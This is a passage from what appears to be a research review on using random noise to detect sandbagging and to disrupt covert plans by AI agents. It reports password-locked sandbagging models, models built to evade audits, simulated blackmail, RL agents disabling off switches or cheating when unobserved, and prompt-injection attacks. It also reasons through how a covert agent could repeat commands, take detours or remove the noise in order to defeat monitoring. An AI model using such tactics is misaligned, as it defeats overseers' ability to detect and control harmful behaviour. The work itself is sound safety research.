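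ξ = (best accuracy over all noise levels and draws) / (average accuracy without noise).

On models instructed to underperform, ξ was typically about 2, which agrees with the earlier research. The two sandbagging models from the game, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B. ξ averaged 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it was performing well. The difference was statistically significant, but values within each group varied by more than the averages differed, so an auditor could learn little from a single value of ξ.

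The ratio is also biased upward, because it compares the best noisy run with an average run. Suppose noise only moves an accuracy of 50% up or down by about 2 points from run to run. The best of 20 such runs would average nearly 54%, so ξ would be about 1.07 even for a model that isn't deliberately underperforming. To know which values of ξ are suspicious, an auditor would need to test models that don't deliberately underperform, using the same number of runs.

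Taylor and colleagues found another reason for the overlap. With and without the password, the further a model's accuracy had fallen below that of the original Llama model, the more it gained from noise (a correlation of 0.74). Fine-tuning can lower a model's score on a task by accident, and noise can recover some of that loss too. Improvement under noise therefore seems to show that a model could do better, but not whether it was underperforming on purpose.

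The blue team recovered the hidden ability much better by fine-tuning each model on a single correct example from a test. On a set of hacking challenges, this raised Cedar's accuracy from 31% to 59% and Oak's from 28% to 64%. But it also raised an honest model's success at tic-tac-toe from 28% to 98%, so, as with noise, an improvement was not proof of sandbagging. The AI Security Institute reports mixed success for the ten detection methods it tested.

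In noughts and crosses, the blue team also mistook an honest model's improvement for strong evidence of sandbagging, an error that randomness could have prevented. The model, Maple, won only 5% of its games, but 48% when the prompt included a record of a game that another player had won. The opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so Maple could win by copying the recorded moves. The example also helped Maple send its moves in the right format. An opponent that sometimes varied its replies would have made copying unreliable, as sticky actions did for the Brute in the Atari games.

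### Does it matter where the noise goes?

The commenter who proposed the chess test objected in general to putting noise inside the model, because the result could depend on the kind of noise, its size and which part of the model it disturbs. A model might also tolerate noise for reasons unrelated to honesty, such as having been trained to resist attacks or to run on low-power hardware that makes small errors. Changing the model's moves requires no knowledge of how it works inside.

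Later results support the first part of this objection. Gan and colleagues added increasing noise to the weights of Qwen3.5-4B, an honest model, while it answered reasoning questions. Its accuracy stayed between 88% and 90%, then suddenly collapsed. Tice and colleagues had described a more predictable decline. An auditor who tested only a few noise levels might therefore see either no change or a model that no longer works.

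The weight-noise method's developers recognised that a model could defeat it if its sandbagging became more resistant to noise than its abilities. They thought the model would have to influence its own training to do this. But a dishonest developer could also prepare a model this way in advance. *Designing Deceptive Model Organisms that Successfully Evade Auditing* (Duddu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such models. Noise recovered an average accuracy of at most 1% from them, compared with 69% from ordinary password-locked models.

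A model may also notice the test. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports that models can detect these disturbances to their internal values. A model that knows it is being tested could change its behaviour, although a model that recognises noise can't necessarily resist it.

Action noise doesn't depend on a model's internals, but a model can still prepare for the test. A chess model that consistently imitates a weaker player can pass however the tester chooses the random moves. Action noise works if the model tries to reach a particular score. Weight noise can work even when the model is imitating a weaker one, as long as the noise disrupts the pretence more easily than the ability.

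Random noise is also a cruder way to change a model than an edit that targets sandbagging directly. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) compared the activations of small models when answering honestly and when sandbagging. The average difference at each layer gave them a direction associated with sandbagging. While the model was sandbagging, they then reset its activations along that direction to the honest value at a single layer.

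This restored the hidden ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96% on questions not used to choose the edit. The edit's position in the network mattered because later layers could write the sandbagging signal again if it came too early, and the answer was already fixed if it came too late. Random noise affects every part of the model at once, so it hits the right place only by luck and usually does other damage too.

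But Tan and colleagues needed examples of the same model answering honestly, which they could produce because they had built the sandbagging themselves. The edit also failed at every layer on a fourth kind of model, whose training had spread the sandbagging across many layers. For an auditor who has no honest examples, the main advantage of noise is that it doesn't require them.

### From a test to a working agent

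An auditor who uses noise can try many random draws and needs only one that exposes the hidden ability. If each draw has a one-in-ten chance of doing so, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 independent draws will. But repetition is a disadvantage for an operator, as the earlier calculation for retries showed.

The auditor can also discard a model that noise has damaged. It doesn't matter if 19 of the 20 noisy copies give nonsense answers, because none of them has to do any work. An operator needs the disturbed agent to keep filing expense claims correctly, so the average effect of the noise matters more than the best result. Since ξ uses the best result, a high ξ does not show that an agent could still do useful work under the same noise.

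Noise that stops a model from sandbagging makes it perform better. This helps an auditor, who can learn from the improvement and keep the model out of use. An operator who left the noise running in a deployed model would gain no protection from it, and if the hidden ability were hacking, the model would become more dangerous.

Most of these experiments also test answers to single questions, which involve no long plan. Taylor and colleagues did find some improvement from noise on noughts and crosses and the hacking challenges, which take several steps, though the results varied more than those for simple questions. But they added the noise to the model's weights, whereas dropping one of an agent's commands leaves the model's abilities intact.

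## What injected errors cost useful agent tasks

An agent whose abilities are intact can still fail if one of its commands doesn't run as written. In the earlier calculation, the 200-step useful task did well under noise only because so few disturbances, one in a hundred, ruined it. Several studies from 2026 injected errors into ordinary agent tasks, and their results give some idea of how realistic that figure is. None included harmful tasks, so they measure how much noise disrupts useful tasks but not how much more it disrupts harmful ones.

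### One wrong argument

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) reports the experiment closest to action noise. The agents answered requests with simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. After an agent wrote its first tool call, Gurram's software changed one argument (a value passed to the tool) before the tool ran. A request for the weather in London might become one for Manchester, or a date might move by 180 days. The new value always had a valid format, so the tool's input checks accepted it. The agent then saw the tool's reply and could call the tool again.

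Gurram ran each model on each task twice, once with the swap and once without, so that task difficulty and model ability were the same in both runs. A program checked which calls had run, what they had changed, and whether the values in the final answer came from the right tool reply. Over 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% without the swap to 74.5% with it.

The agents solved 516 of the tasks without the swap, and failed 286 of those (55%) with it. In another 47 pairs of runs, the agent failed without the swap and succeeded with it. Two runs of the same agent therefore differ somewhat by chance, so the swap probably did not cause all 286 failures.

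The average understates the damage from a wrong call that runs, because some agents hardly used their tools. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 disturbed runs. Its error rate was already about 95%, so the swap barely changed it. In the 376 pairs where the disturbed agent ran at least one call and the tools accepted all of its calls, errors rose by 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%. These agents failed 67% of the tasks they had solved without the swap. This comparison is more open to bias than the overall one, because it selects pairs by what happened after the swap.

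The agents rarely repaired the error. In 157 of the 286 newly failed tasks, they never repeated the call with the right value. In most of the others, they left out a necessary call, refused the task or invented an answer.

All seven models are old by late-2026 standards, and the harness itself caused many errors. It did not show the agents what arguments each tool expected, and it ended a run as soon as the agent wrote a final answer, even if a tool call was still pending. When Gurram showed GPT-4o-mini the expected arguments, the model's accuracy without the swap rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. A newer agent in a better harness might also repair more of its wrong calls.

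Still, 67% is a rough estimate of d, the share of disturbances that ruin an attempt, for swapped arguments in short tasks. With that d, if noise disturbs one call in 100, a task with two calls fails only about 1% more often. A task with 50 calls would survive the noise 71% of the time, less than the 78% calculated earlier for the 50-step covert plan. But most long tasks probably include many calls whose exact arguments matter less, so their average d should be lower.

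An operator could easily overlook this harm to useful tasks. When three language models judged the same pairs by comparing the final answers with short task descriptions, the error rate they measured rose by only 2.5 points. The judges couldn't tell whether a reported temperature belonged to the right city, and they marked many correct answers wrong even without the swap.

### Disturbing what the agent reads

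Two larger studies changed the information that reaches the agent, not its commands. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) disturbed either the user's messages or the tools' replies in customer-service, delivery and search tasks. A language model wrote the noise, using a prompt that the researchers had tuned to hurt one strong model as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable, so this noise is harsher than purely random errors.

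Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average. Bad tool replies did more damage than confusing messages from the user. On one set of customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded 81% of the time without noise, 72% with disturbed user messages and 61% with disturbed tool replies. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often work out what a user meant but has no other source for the facts a tool was supposed to supply.

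The success rate depends a lot on the kind of bad reply. The table shows the rates for shop-order tasks, while the examples come from a different task, in which a traveller asks how many suitcases a ticket allows.

| Tool reply | Example | GPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | One bag, economy class | 73.2% | 79.5% |
| Irrelevant details added | Timestamps and log numbers | 66.7% | 72.4% |
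| Misleading hint added | "Passengers often bring extra bags free" | 54.5% | 58.1% |
| Wrong facts | Three bags, first class | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| Facts missing | No cabin class or baggage fees | 40.8% | 45.3% |
| Failure | "Service unavailable" | 34.8% | 39.3% |

The ranking of replies by damage varies between types of task. Small differences mean little, since GPT-5.2's score on delivery tasks without noise was 51.0% in one set of runs and 62.1% in another. On average, outright failures were the most damaging kind of reply, although they are the easiest to recognise. Recognising a failure doesn't help an agent that has no other way to get the information.

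For most models, noise in the middle of a task did more harm than noise near the start or end. The researchers' explanation is that an agent is cautious early on and has few choices left near the end, while in the middle it tends to accept new information and build on it. An operator could in theory limit the damage to useful tasks by disturbing mainly the first and last steps, but the noise might then also miss the important steps of a covert plan.

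In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They changed one of four things: the user's request, the written procedures for the task, the notes carried over from earlier work, or the description of a tool. Each change removed information, added something irrelevant or introduced an error, so every task had 12 disturbed versions to compare with the original.

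Average scores fell from 70.3 to 55.0 (a relative loss of 21.8%) on office work in banking, consulting and law, and from 25.0 to 18.4 (26.4%) on tasks involving various software applications. Injected errors therefore still lower the scores of newer models. On the office tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 5.7% of its score and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6%, although DeepSeek had the higher score without noise. Each model attempted only 25 undisturbed tasks per benchmark, so the figures for individual models are rough.

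On the software tasks, removing information from the user's request did by far the most damage. The agent could then succeed only by asking for what was missing. On the office tasks, the different errors did more similar amounts of damage, with wrong procedures slightly worse than the rest.

*Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) proposes training agents in noisy environments to make them more robust, which might reduce such losses.

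### Extra computation and unnoticed errors

Success rates also don't measure how much work an agent needs to succeed. Xu and colleagues measured this for one model, Hunyuan-3-High, by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Under noise, the average successful run used 73% more tokens. When failed runs were counted too, the model completed 44% fewer tasks per million tokens.

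The median successful run cost about the same as before. A few very long runs caused the increase, for example when the agent kept guessing how a wrongly described tool worked. With noise, an operator may therefore see an occasional runaway job while most jobs look normal.

Giving a real tool a false description lowered this model's success rate by 21 points, while adding a nonexistent tool or removing a real one lowered it by about five. A tool with a false description still runs without an error message, so the agent gets no sign that it has misunderstood the tool. Each comparison rests on only about 20 tasks.

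Agents that fail in this way often show no sign of noticing a problem. Xu and colleagues read the full records of 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a disturbed task after succeeding at the original. In 27 of them, the agent never mentioned a possible problem. It briefly expressed doubt in two, and in the last it identified a problem but gave up without asking the user. The most common first mistake, in 13 runs, was accepting a false value and using it in later steps. Because all 30 runs were failures, we can't tell from them how often an agent notices an error and recovers.

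### Loud and quiet failures

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) also recorded successes, and counted noticing a fault separately from recovering from it. Six models worked on 24 tasks using simulated tools, such as file systems, travel booking and share trading. Each disturbed run contained one of four kinds of fault. Three produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool, or an argument the tool no longer recognised. The fourth replaced part of a tool's reply with a plausible wrong value, for example by raising or lowering a number by 20% to 60%.

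A run counted as recovered if it left the simulated system in the same final state as an undisturbed run by the same model. Two undisturbed runs matched only 63.3% of the time, so that is the baseline for the recovery rates.

| Fault | Agent treated the reply as a problem | Recovered | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |
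| Unrecognised argument | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |

Agents noticed about nine in ten of the loud failures and six in ten of the quiet ones. Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery, and Kraishan points out that it is the only fault that retrying cannot fix. This may also explain why outright failures did so much damage in AgentNoiseBench, if the agents there could not retry to get the information.

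The recovery rate for wrong values is inflated because it ignores what the agent told the user. An agent that reads a false fuel level and reports it has changed nothing in the simulated car, so the run can still count as recovered. Gurram's program checked the final answers, and wrong arguments did far more damage in that test. Gurram's swap also made the tool do something the agent hadn't asked for, whereas Kraishan's wrong values changed only the tool's reply.

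Kraishan told two versions of one model to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, but this did not make them notice more faults. Models that reason at length before acting noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. The reasoning models changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often, but recovered about as often.

The extra steps give a rough value for c, the number of extra steps per repair in the earlier formula. If each repair adds between 0.53 and 1.85 steps, disturbing one command in ten would lengthen the 200-step useful task to between 211 and 245 steps. The earlier calculation assumed three extra steps per repair and gave 284. The true number per repair is probably higher than Kraishan's averages, since they include runs that never repaired the fault and runs that stopped at the limit of 15 tool calls.

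### Errors that look like success

Action noise can also cause hidden errors if the operator drops a command but tells the agent that it worked. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes a fault of this kind. An agent asks the booking system to change a flight, and the system reports success but leaves the reservation unchanged. The agent can discover the error by looking up the reservation, but in one example it does so only after telling the customer that the flight has changed.

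Across four kinds of false information, He et al. counted 44 runs in which the agent relied on a false claim and evidence against it also appeared. The evidence arrived before the agent first used the affected fact in 17 of these runs and afterward in the other 27. In most of these runs, then, the agent acted before seeing the evidence, which is less careless than ignoring it.

Finding the error may not be enough if a wrong action has already changed something. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) led agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard into a wrong state, then let them continue. The strongest open-weight agent tested, EvoCUA-32B, returned to the earlier state less than 1% of the time. Explicitly telling agents to restore that state raised their success rate at doing so by about 18 points on average. But an agent can often finish a task without first undoing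 its mistake, so these figures don't measure how many tasks the agents failed.

Noise can help with useful work. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), an agent trying to open a mechanical puzzle often repeated the same useless actions until it ran out of attempts. When the researchers randomly gave it false information about the puzzle's state, it got stuck in loops less often, and it succeeded more often with moderate noise. The noise affected the agent's observations, not its actions, but a random action might break a loop in the same way.

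### Choosing how visible the noise should be

Dropping a command and returning an error, much like a timeout, is the form of action noise that disrupts useful work least. The agent usually notices, tries again and loses little.

A harmful agent gets the same error message. In the earlier example of the copied file, it could try again to delete the log entry, probably before anyone read the entry.

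Taken at face value, the drop in Kraishan's recovery rates from 63.3% to 59.6% after a timeout means that about 6% of timeouts ruin a run that would otherwise have matched. If that were true of both useful and harmful work, disturbing one command in ten would leave the 50-step covert plan with a 74% chance of success and the 200-step useful task with about 30%, even without counting extra steps. But the drop is small enough to be chance, so the real figure could be close to zero, and the noise would then hardly affect either plan. In either case, visible noise would do little or nothing to break harmful plans more than useful ones, unless the failed command itself got the agent caught.

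Quiet noise, where an action fails but the system reports success, is harder to repair. If the system falsely reports that the log entry is gone, a careless agent may leave the evidence in place. But quiet noise can also send a customer to the airport for a flight that nobody rebooked. A covert agent has a strong reason to check that the entry is gone, perhaps stronger than an ordinary agent's reason to check a routine booking, so quiet noise might disrupt useful work more than the covert plan.

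The operator could also tell the agent about each disturbance after a delay. An agent that learns in the evening that it filed a hotel bill under "meals" can still correct the claim, but if it learns then that it failed to delete a log entry, somebody may have already read the entry. The delay would favour useful work when mistakes can be corrected later. It would work badly for tasks whose later steps build on the error, as they did in the 13 runs where DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted a false value and carried on.

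## Agents that correct errors or plan around noise

Developers are trying to build agents that would catch a false value like that one, because an agent can't finish long tasks reliably unless it notices and fixes its mistakes. But an agent that can repair a disturbed expense claim can probably repair a disturbed covert plan too. This is the most serious objection to the safety proposal, because it would mean that noise offers the least protection against the most capable agents.

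### Accuracy per step

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests how long language models can carry out a plan they are given. The model gets a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so a wrong total means the model made a mistake in carrying out the steps.

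Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them. The longest task it can complete with probability s then has about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. The middle column of the table applies this formula with s = 50%. The last column adds hypothetical noise that ruins 1% of steps beyond repair.

| Accuracy per step | Steps without noise | Steps with irreparable noise |
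|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 34 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 63 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 68 |

Making a hundredth as many mistakes lets the model complete tasks a hundred times as long without noise, but only twice as long with noise whose effects it can't repair. If the most accurate model could repair 99 of every 100 disturbances, it would manage about 3,500 steps. An agent's ability to repair errors can therefore matter more under noise than its ability to avoid them.

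Real models don't stay equally accurate throughout a task. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but when it had to answer without reasoning first, its chance of still being right fell below 50% within 15 turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial records containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models coped better with long, error-free records, but errors still misled them. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning and suggest that the models continue the pattern in the record, including its mistakes.

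Reasoning before answering removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained to reason were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Showing a non-reasoning model only the most recent turns also helped, but telling models to recheck the total at every turn had mixed results.

This partly answers the earlier question of whether each disturbance makes an agent more error-prone for a while, which would harm long useful tasks more than short covert plans. Agents that reason seem able to avoid this. However, Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly, even when the previous total was wrong. So the test shows that reasoning kept one error from leading to others, but not that the models repaired the first error.

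Reasoning also let models do far more in a single answer. None of the large models tested could reliably add more than six numbers without it, but GPT-5 with reasoning added 2,176 at an accuracy of at least 80%, and Claude 4 Sonnet added 432. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error every 9,750 steps. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.

### A million steps by voting

A system can also correct errors by asking a model the same question several times. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that used this method to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly.

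MAKER treats each move as a separate task:

1. It gives a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, a general strategy, the current arrangement of disks and the previous move.
2. The model answers with the next move and the arrangement that should result.
3. MAKER discards answers that are very long or badly formatted, because these often come from confused reasoning.
4. It repeats the question until one answer has k more votes than any other, then uses that answer to set up the next question.

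If a single vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes agree on the same wrong answer (the worst case), the vote picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p at 99.9%, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about one in a thousand for k = 1, one in a million for k = 2 and one in a billion for k = 3. The chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error is practically zero for k = 1, 35% for k = 2 and 99.9% for k = 3. MAKER used k = 3. The required k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need slightly more votes per step.

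These figures depend on the errors being independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. But one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting, so some moves were much harder than others. If a model gives the same wrong answer most of the time, voting will usually select that answer. Sinha and colleagues got little benefit from majority voting on their addition task, perhaps because all the votes came from a model reading the same record of past mistakes. MAKER's model doesn't see such a record.

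Voting protects against noise only if the noise comes before the votes are counted. If a program replaced one answer in ten before the count, each vote would be right about 90% of the time, and requiring a lead of eight votes would still give MAKER a 97% chance of solving the puzzle. If the program instead changed one move in a million after the count, the chance of an error-free run would be at most 35%, however many votes MAKER collected.

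Action noise would come after the votes are counted. MAKER would be especially vulnerable because, like an open-loop plan, it relies on the arrangement the model predicted without looking at the real disks. An agent that looked at the disks after each move could see a wrong move and reverse it. Every legal move can be undone, so the puzzle has no dead ends. If noise replaced one move in ten with another legal move, and each repair took two extra moves, the agent would still finish, and the earlier formula for repairs gives a total of about 1.31 million moves, 25% more than without noise.

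An agent can also protect a step without checking whether it worked, by issuing the same command several times. If noise independently drops one command in ten, it drops all three copies of a command only once in a thousand. Repetition can make a covert step easier to protect than a useful one, because deleting a log entry again changes nothing, while repeating a payment can send the money twice.

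Meyerson and colleagues argue that splitting work this finely could make AI safer, since each model call receives little information and can affect little. MAKER's strategy also appeared in every prompt, so a covert plan carried out the same way would have to be in the prompts, where an operator could read it.

### Training with disturbances

Go-Explore's retraining taught Atari-playing agents to tolerate noise, and similar training works for language-model agents. *Learning to Act under Noise* describes a method called NoisyAgent, in which agents practise customer-service and similar tasks while another language model interferes. The interference may make users vague, have them change their minds or add irrelevant details, or cause tools to return much the same kinds of bad replies as in AgentNoiseBench.

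The agent attempts each task 64 times, and noise disturbs at most half of the attempts. Training rewards attempts that do better than others under the same conditions, so a disturbed attempt doesn't count as bad just because it was harder. The noise starts mild, and when the success rate under one kind of noise comes within five percentage points of the rate without it, the method makes that noise harder and more frequent.

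The table compares the average success rates of Qwen3-32B after NoisyAgent training and after GSPO, the ordinary training method that NoisyAgent builds on.

| Task | Noisy test, GSPO | Noisy test, NoisyAgent | Clean test, GSPO | Clean test, NoisyAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 37.7% | 43.2% | 58.6% | 60.3% |
| Airline | 39.0% | 46.0% | 46.5% | 49.5% |
| Food delivery | 23.8% | 28.8% | 27.3% | 29.0% |

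NoisyAgent did better in every case, including the clean tests. In retail, noise still reduced its successes by 28%, compared with 36% for ordinary training. In food delivery, noise reduced them by only about 1%, compared with 13% for ordinary training.

The benefit of training with noise depends on how the noise is added. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, succeeded on 13.3% of noisy delivery tasks after training with noise in every attempt, 16.0% after training without noise, and 21.5% after training with the full method. An operator who left action noise on throughout training could therefore end up with a worse agent than one trained without noise.

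The study disturbed messages and tool replies, not commands, and included no harmful tasks. Still, an agent could also use what it learned in a covert plan.

Many agents are much worse at repair than the objection implies. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) studied errors caused by faults in the hardware that runs a model. The agents repaired between 3.3% and 25.9% of malformed tool calls. In some cases an agent saw that its intended change hadn't happened, and in others it compared its call with the tool's required format and corrected the mismatch. These faults affected the model itself, so an agent might repair more errors when only its commands are disturbed.

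### Avoiding the risky route

An agent that expects noise can also choose a plan in which slips do less harm. The section *Q-learning* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning gives a well-known example. An agent crosses a grid from one bottom corner to the other, and all the squares between those two corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each ordinary step and 100 points for falling, which also returns it to the start. One action in ten is random.

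Sutton and Barto compare two learning methods. Both estimate the value Q of each action in each square, meaning the total reward that the agent can expect after taking it. After receiving reward r and reaching a new square s′, they move the estimate towards one of these targets:

- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which assumes that the agent will take the best next action.
- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the agent's actual next action, even if it is random.

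The number γ, which sets how much later rewards count, is 1 here. Q-learning finds the shortest route, along the edge of the cliff, and sometimes falls off. Sarsa finds a longer route through the upper part of the grid and earns more points while the random actions continue.

A small detour avoids most of the danger. The cliff is ten squares wide, and a random action moves the agent down a quarter of the time, so an agent walking along the edge has about a 22% chance of falling on each crossing. One row higher, it would normally have to slip down twice in a row to fall, so the chance drops to about 0.6% for only two extra steps. A covert plan would gain just as much from a detour that added similarly few steps.

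Both methods end up taking the edge route if the randomness gradually disappears. An agent that could tell when an operator had switched off the noise might likewise return to a more precise plan.

In the cliff example, the agent can only adapt to the noise, but in a small world from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), its own choice determines how noisy its actions are. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a piece of gold and loses 1 for each step. On the way, it can drink whisky for another 5 points, but afterwards 90% of its actions are random. A version of the Rainbow program that used Q-learning drank the whisky, while a version that used Sarsa learned to walk around it.

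Four language models have since scored close to the estimated maximum of about 45 points in this world, with averages between 43.8 and 47.9 (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*). The prompts did not explain what the whisky does, so the high scores are not good evidence that the models predicted the noise and avoided it.

### Removing the noise

The designers wanted the agent to avoid the whisky, but the same ability can lead an agent to disable a safety measure. In another of Leike and colleagues' worlds, the agent must pass through a square where it has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the attempt, unless it first takes a detour to press a button. The learning program A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow, which uses Q-learning, left the button unpressed only when it learned from the action actually carried out, not the one it had proposed.

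Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested four learning methods on both problems. They used a smaller whisky world, where the random actions tended to lead away from the gold.

| Method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

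Virtual Sarsa learns as if its chosen next action will be carried out, while empirical Sarsa learns from the next action actually carried out. Evolution strategies try many variations of an agent and favour those with the highest total reward. Methods that ignored the interference left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while methods that took it into account tampered with the switch and avoided the whisky.

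In a third test, a supervisor simulated the agent before letting it act. If the agent cheated in the simulation, the supervisor replaced its real action with one that lowered its reward. In all 100 runs, evolution strategies produced an agent that behaved well in the simulation and cheated in reality. The result shows that training for total reward can teach an agent to get around interference with its actions, although the interference in this test wasn't random.

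Langlois and Everitt also proved that a solution to Q-learning's equations is the best behaviour for a world without interference. An operator could therefore try to train an agent that ignores action noise and has no reason to avoid or remove it. But such an agent would also walk along the cliff edge during useful work. Methods like GSPO would probably teach an agent to account for the noise, because they reward the outcome of a whole attempt, as evolution strategies do.

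A language model may not need training to remove the noise. If it reads about the noise in the operator's documentation, or sees its own commands go missing, it can work out that removing the noise would help. Even an honest agent has this incentive, because its expense claims would succeed more often without the noise. The operator would have to put the noise program somewhere the agent couldn't change it.

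### What repairs cost and reveal

A defender of the proposal can reply that repairs take time and leave traces, both of which make a covert plan riskier. The NoisyAgent experiments provide good evidence that repairs take time. Before NoisyAgent training, Qwen3-8B made an average of 7.1 tool calls per retail task without noise and 13.9 with it. After training, the averages were 6.7 and 11.4, so the agent still needed 70% more calls with noise than without it.

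Extra steps give a monitor more chances to detect a harmful plan, but also more chances to raise a false alarm. If the monitor has a 2% chance of recognising each step of the 50-step covert plan, it would catch the plan 64% of the time. If noise disturbs one command in ten and the agent repairs every disturbance with three extra steps, the plan grows to about 71 steps and the monitor catches it 76% of the time. The useful task also grows, from 200 steps to 286. If the monitor raises a false alarm on one useful step in a thousand, the chance of at least one false alarm during the task rises from 18% to 25%.

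There is less evidence that repairs leave traces a monitor could use. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors, recorded recovery separately from recognition of the error, because an agent can get back on course without any identifiable moment of recognition. The repeated command may then be the only sign of the repair.

That command can still be informative, because the operator has a record of what the noise program dropped. Suppose an agent tries to delete a log entry, the program drops the command, and the agent immediately reissues it. The first attempt could have been a careless mistake, but the second makes that less likely. An operator could review only the commands that agents repeat after a disturbance, which would be roughly one in ten at this noise level. Somebody would still have to recognise that the deletion was wrong.

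## What random faults and sampling do to harmful behaviour in language-model agents

The obvious way to test random disturbance is to apply it to agents that sometimes misbehave and count how often they still do. The closest published experiments disturb an agent's weights, its choice of words or the replies from its tools, rather than its commands. They also raise the problem that a disturbance can change what an agent tries to do, as well as whether it succeeds. The earlier arithmetic did not include this effect.

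### Two flipped bits

In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues imitated memory errors in the hardware that runs a model. Before each disturbed run, they picked one of the model's weights at random and flipped two of the bits that store it. They flipped two because modern graphics processors can correct a single wrong bit. Depending on which bits flip, the weight may barely change or may grow by an enormous factor. The agent then did its whole task with the damaged weight, while its tools worked normally.

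The study covers 218 tasks from three collections. In HomeBench, the agent controls devices in a smart home. In AgentDojo, it does an ordinary task, but an attacker has planted a malicious instruction in some of the material it reads. In Agentic Misalignment, it works in a simulated company where it has a motive and an opportunity to do harm, for example by blackmailing someone. The researchers ran each task 8 to 13 times without a fault and 15 to 25 times with one, drawing a new fault for each run, for a total of 6,814 runs.

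| Measure | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Granite4.1-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-home requests carried out correctly | 75.6% → 71.4% | not tested | not tested |
| AgentDojo: useful task completed | 56.0% → 52.3% | 51.0% → 57.0% | 32.0% → 28.4% |
| AgentDojo: planted instruction obeyed | 32.7% → 32.5% | 2.6% → 3.0% | 51.3% → 49.7% |
| Simulated company: harmful action | 33.3% → 42.2% | 5.6% → 3.4% | 5.6% → 4.5% |

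Faults reduced Qwen3.6's successes by about 6% in the smart home and 7% in AgentDojo. They did not make it noticeably less likely to obey planted instructions, and its harmful actions in the simulated company became more common. If these figures were exact, the faults would have disrupted useful behaviour more than harmful behaviour, at least in this model, which is the opposite of what the safety proposal requires.

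The measured rates of harmful action are far from exact. Without faults, all three rates are multiples of one in eighteen, which suggests that each model had only about 18 undisturbed runs. With so few runs, the rise from 33.3% to 42.2% in one model could easily be chance, and the falls in the other two amount to less than one run in 18. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from an agent's ordinary variation.

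The scoring may also miss some harm. *Prism*, a post about an automated system for studying such tests, reports that small changes to GPT-4.1's prompt led the model to blackmail people indirectly, such as by asking an ally to do it. The scorers built into Agentic Misalignment counted blackmail only if the model mentioned its leverage in an email to the victim. A fault that led an agent to use the indirect method could therefore appear to reduce blackmail.

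The result for planted instructions is firmer but narrower. To exclude broken agents, Rubey and colleagues compared only pairs of runs in which the agent did the useful task correctly and read the planted instruction. The result therefore covers only faults that leave an agent able to work, and these changed the attackers' success rate by at most 1.6 percentage points in any model. A fault that disabled the agent would stop both the attack and the useful task.

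In 1.3% to 11.3% of AgentDojo runs, depending on the model, faults made the agent repeat a single token until it reached its limit. Across the three collections, faults made Qwen3.6 write 38% more tokens, and runs with this repetition accounted for 96% of the increase. Other faults were harder to notice because the agent still wrote fluently and issued valid commands while misreading a number, updating a transaction without good reason or alerting the wrong person.

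### One fault that helped the attacker

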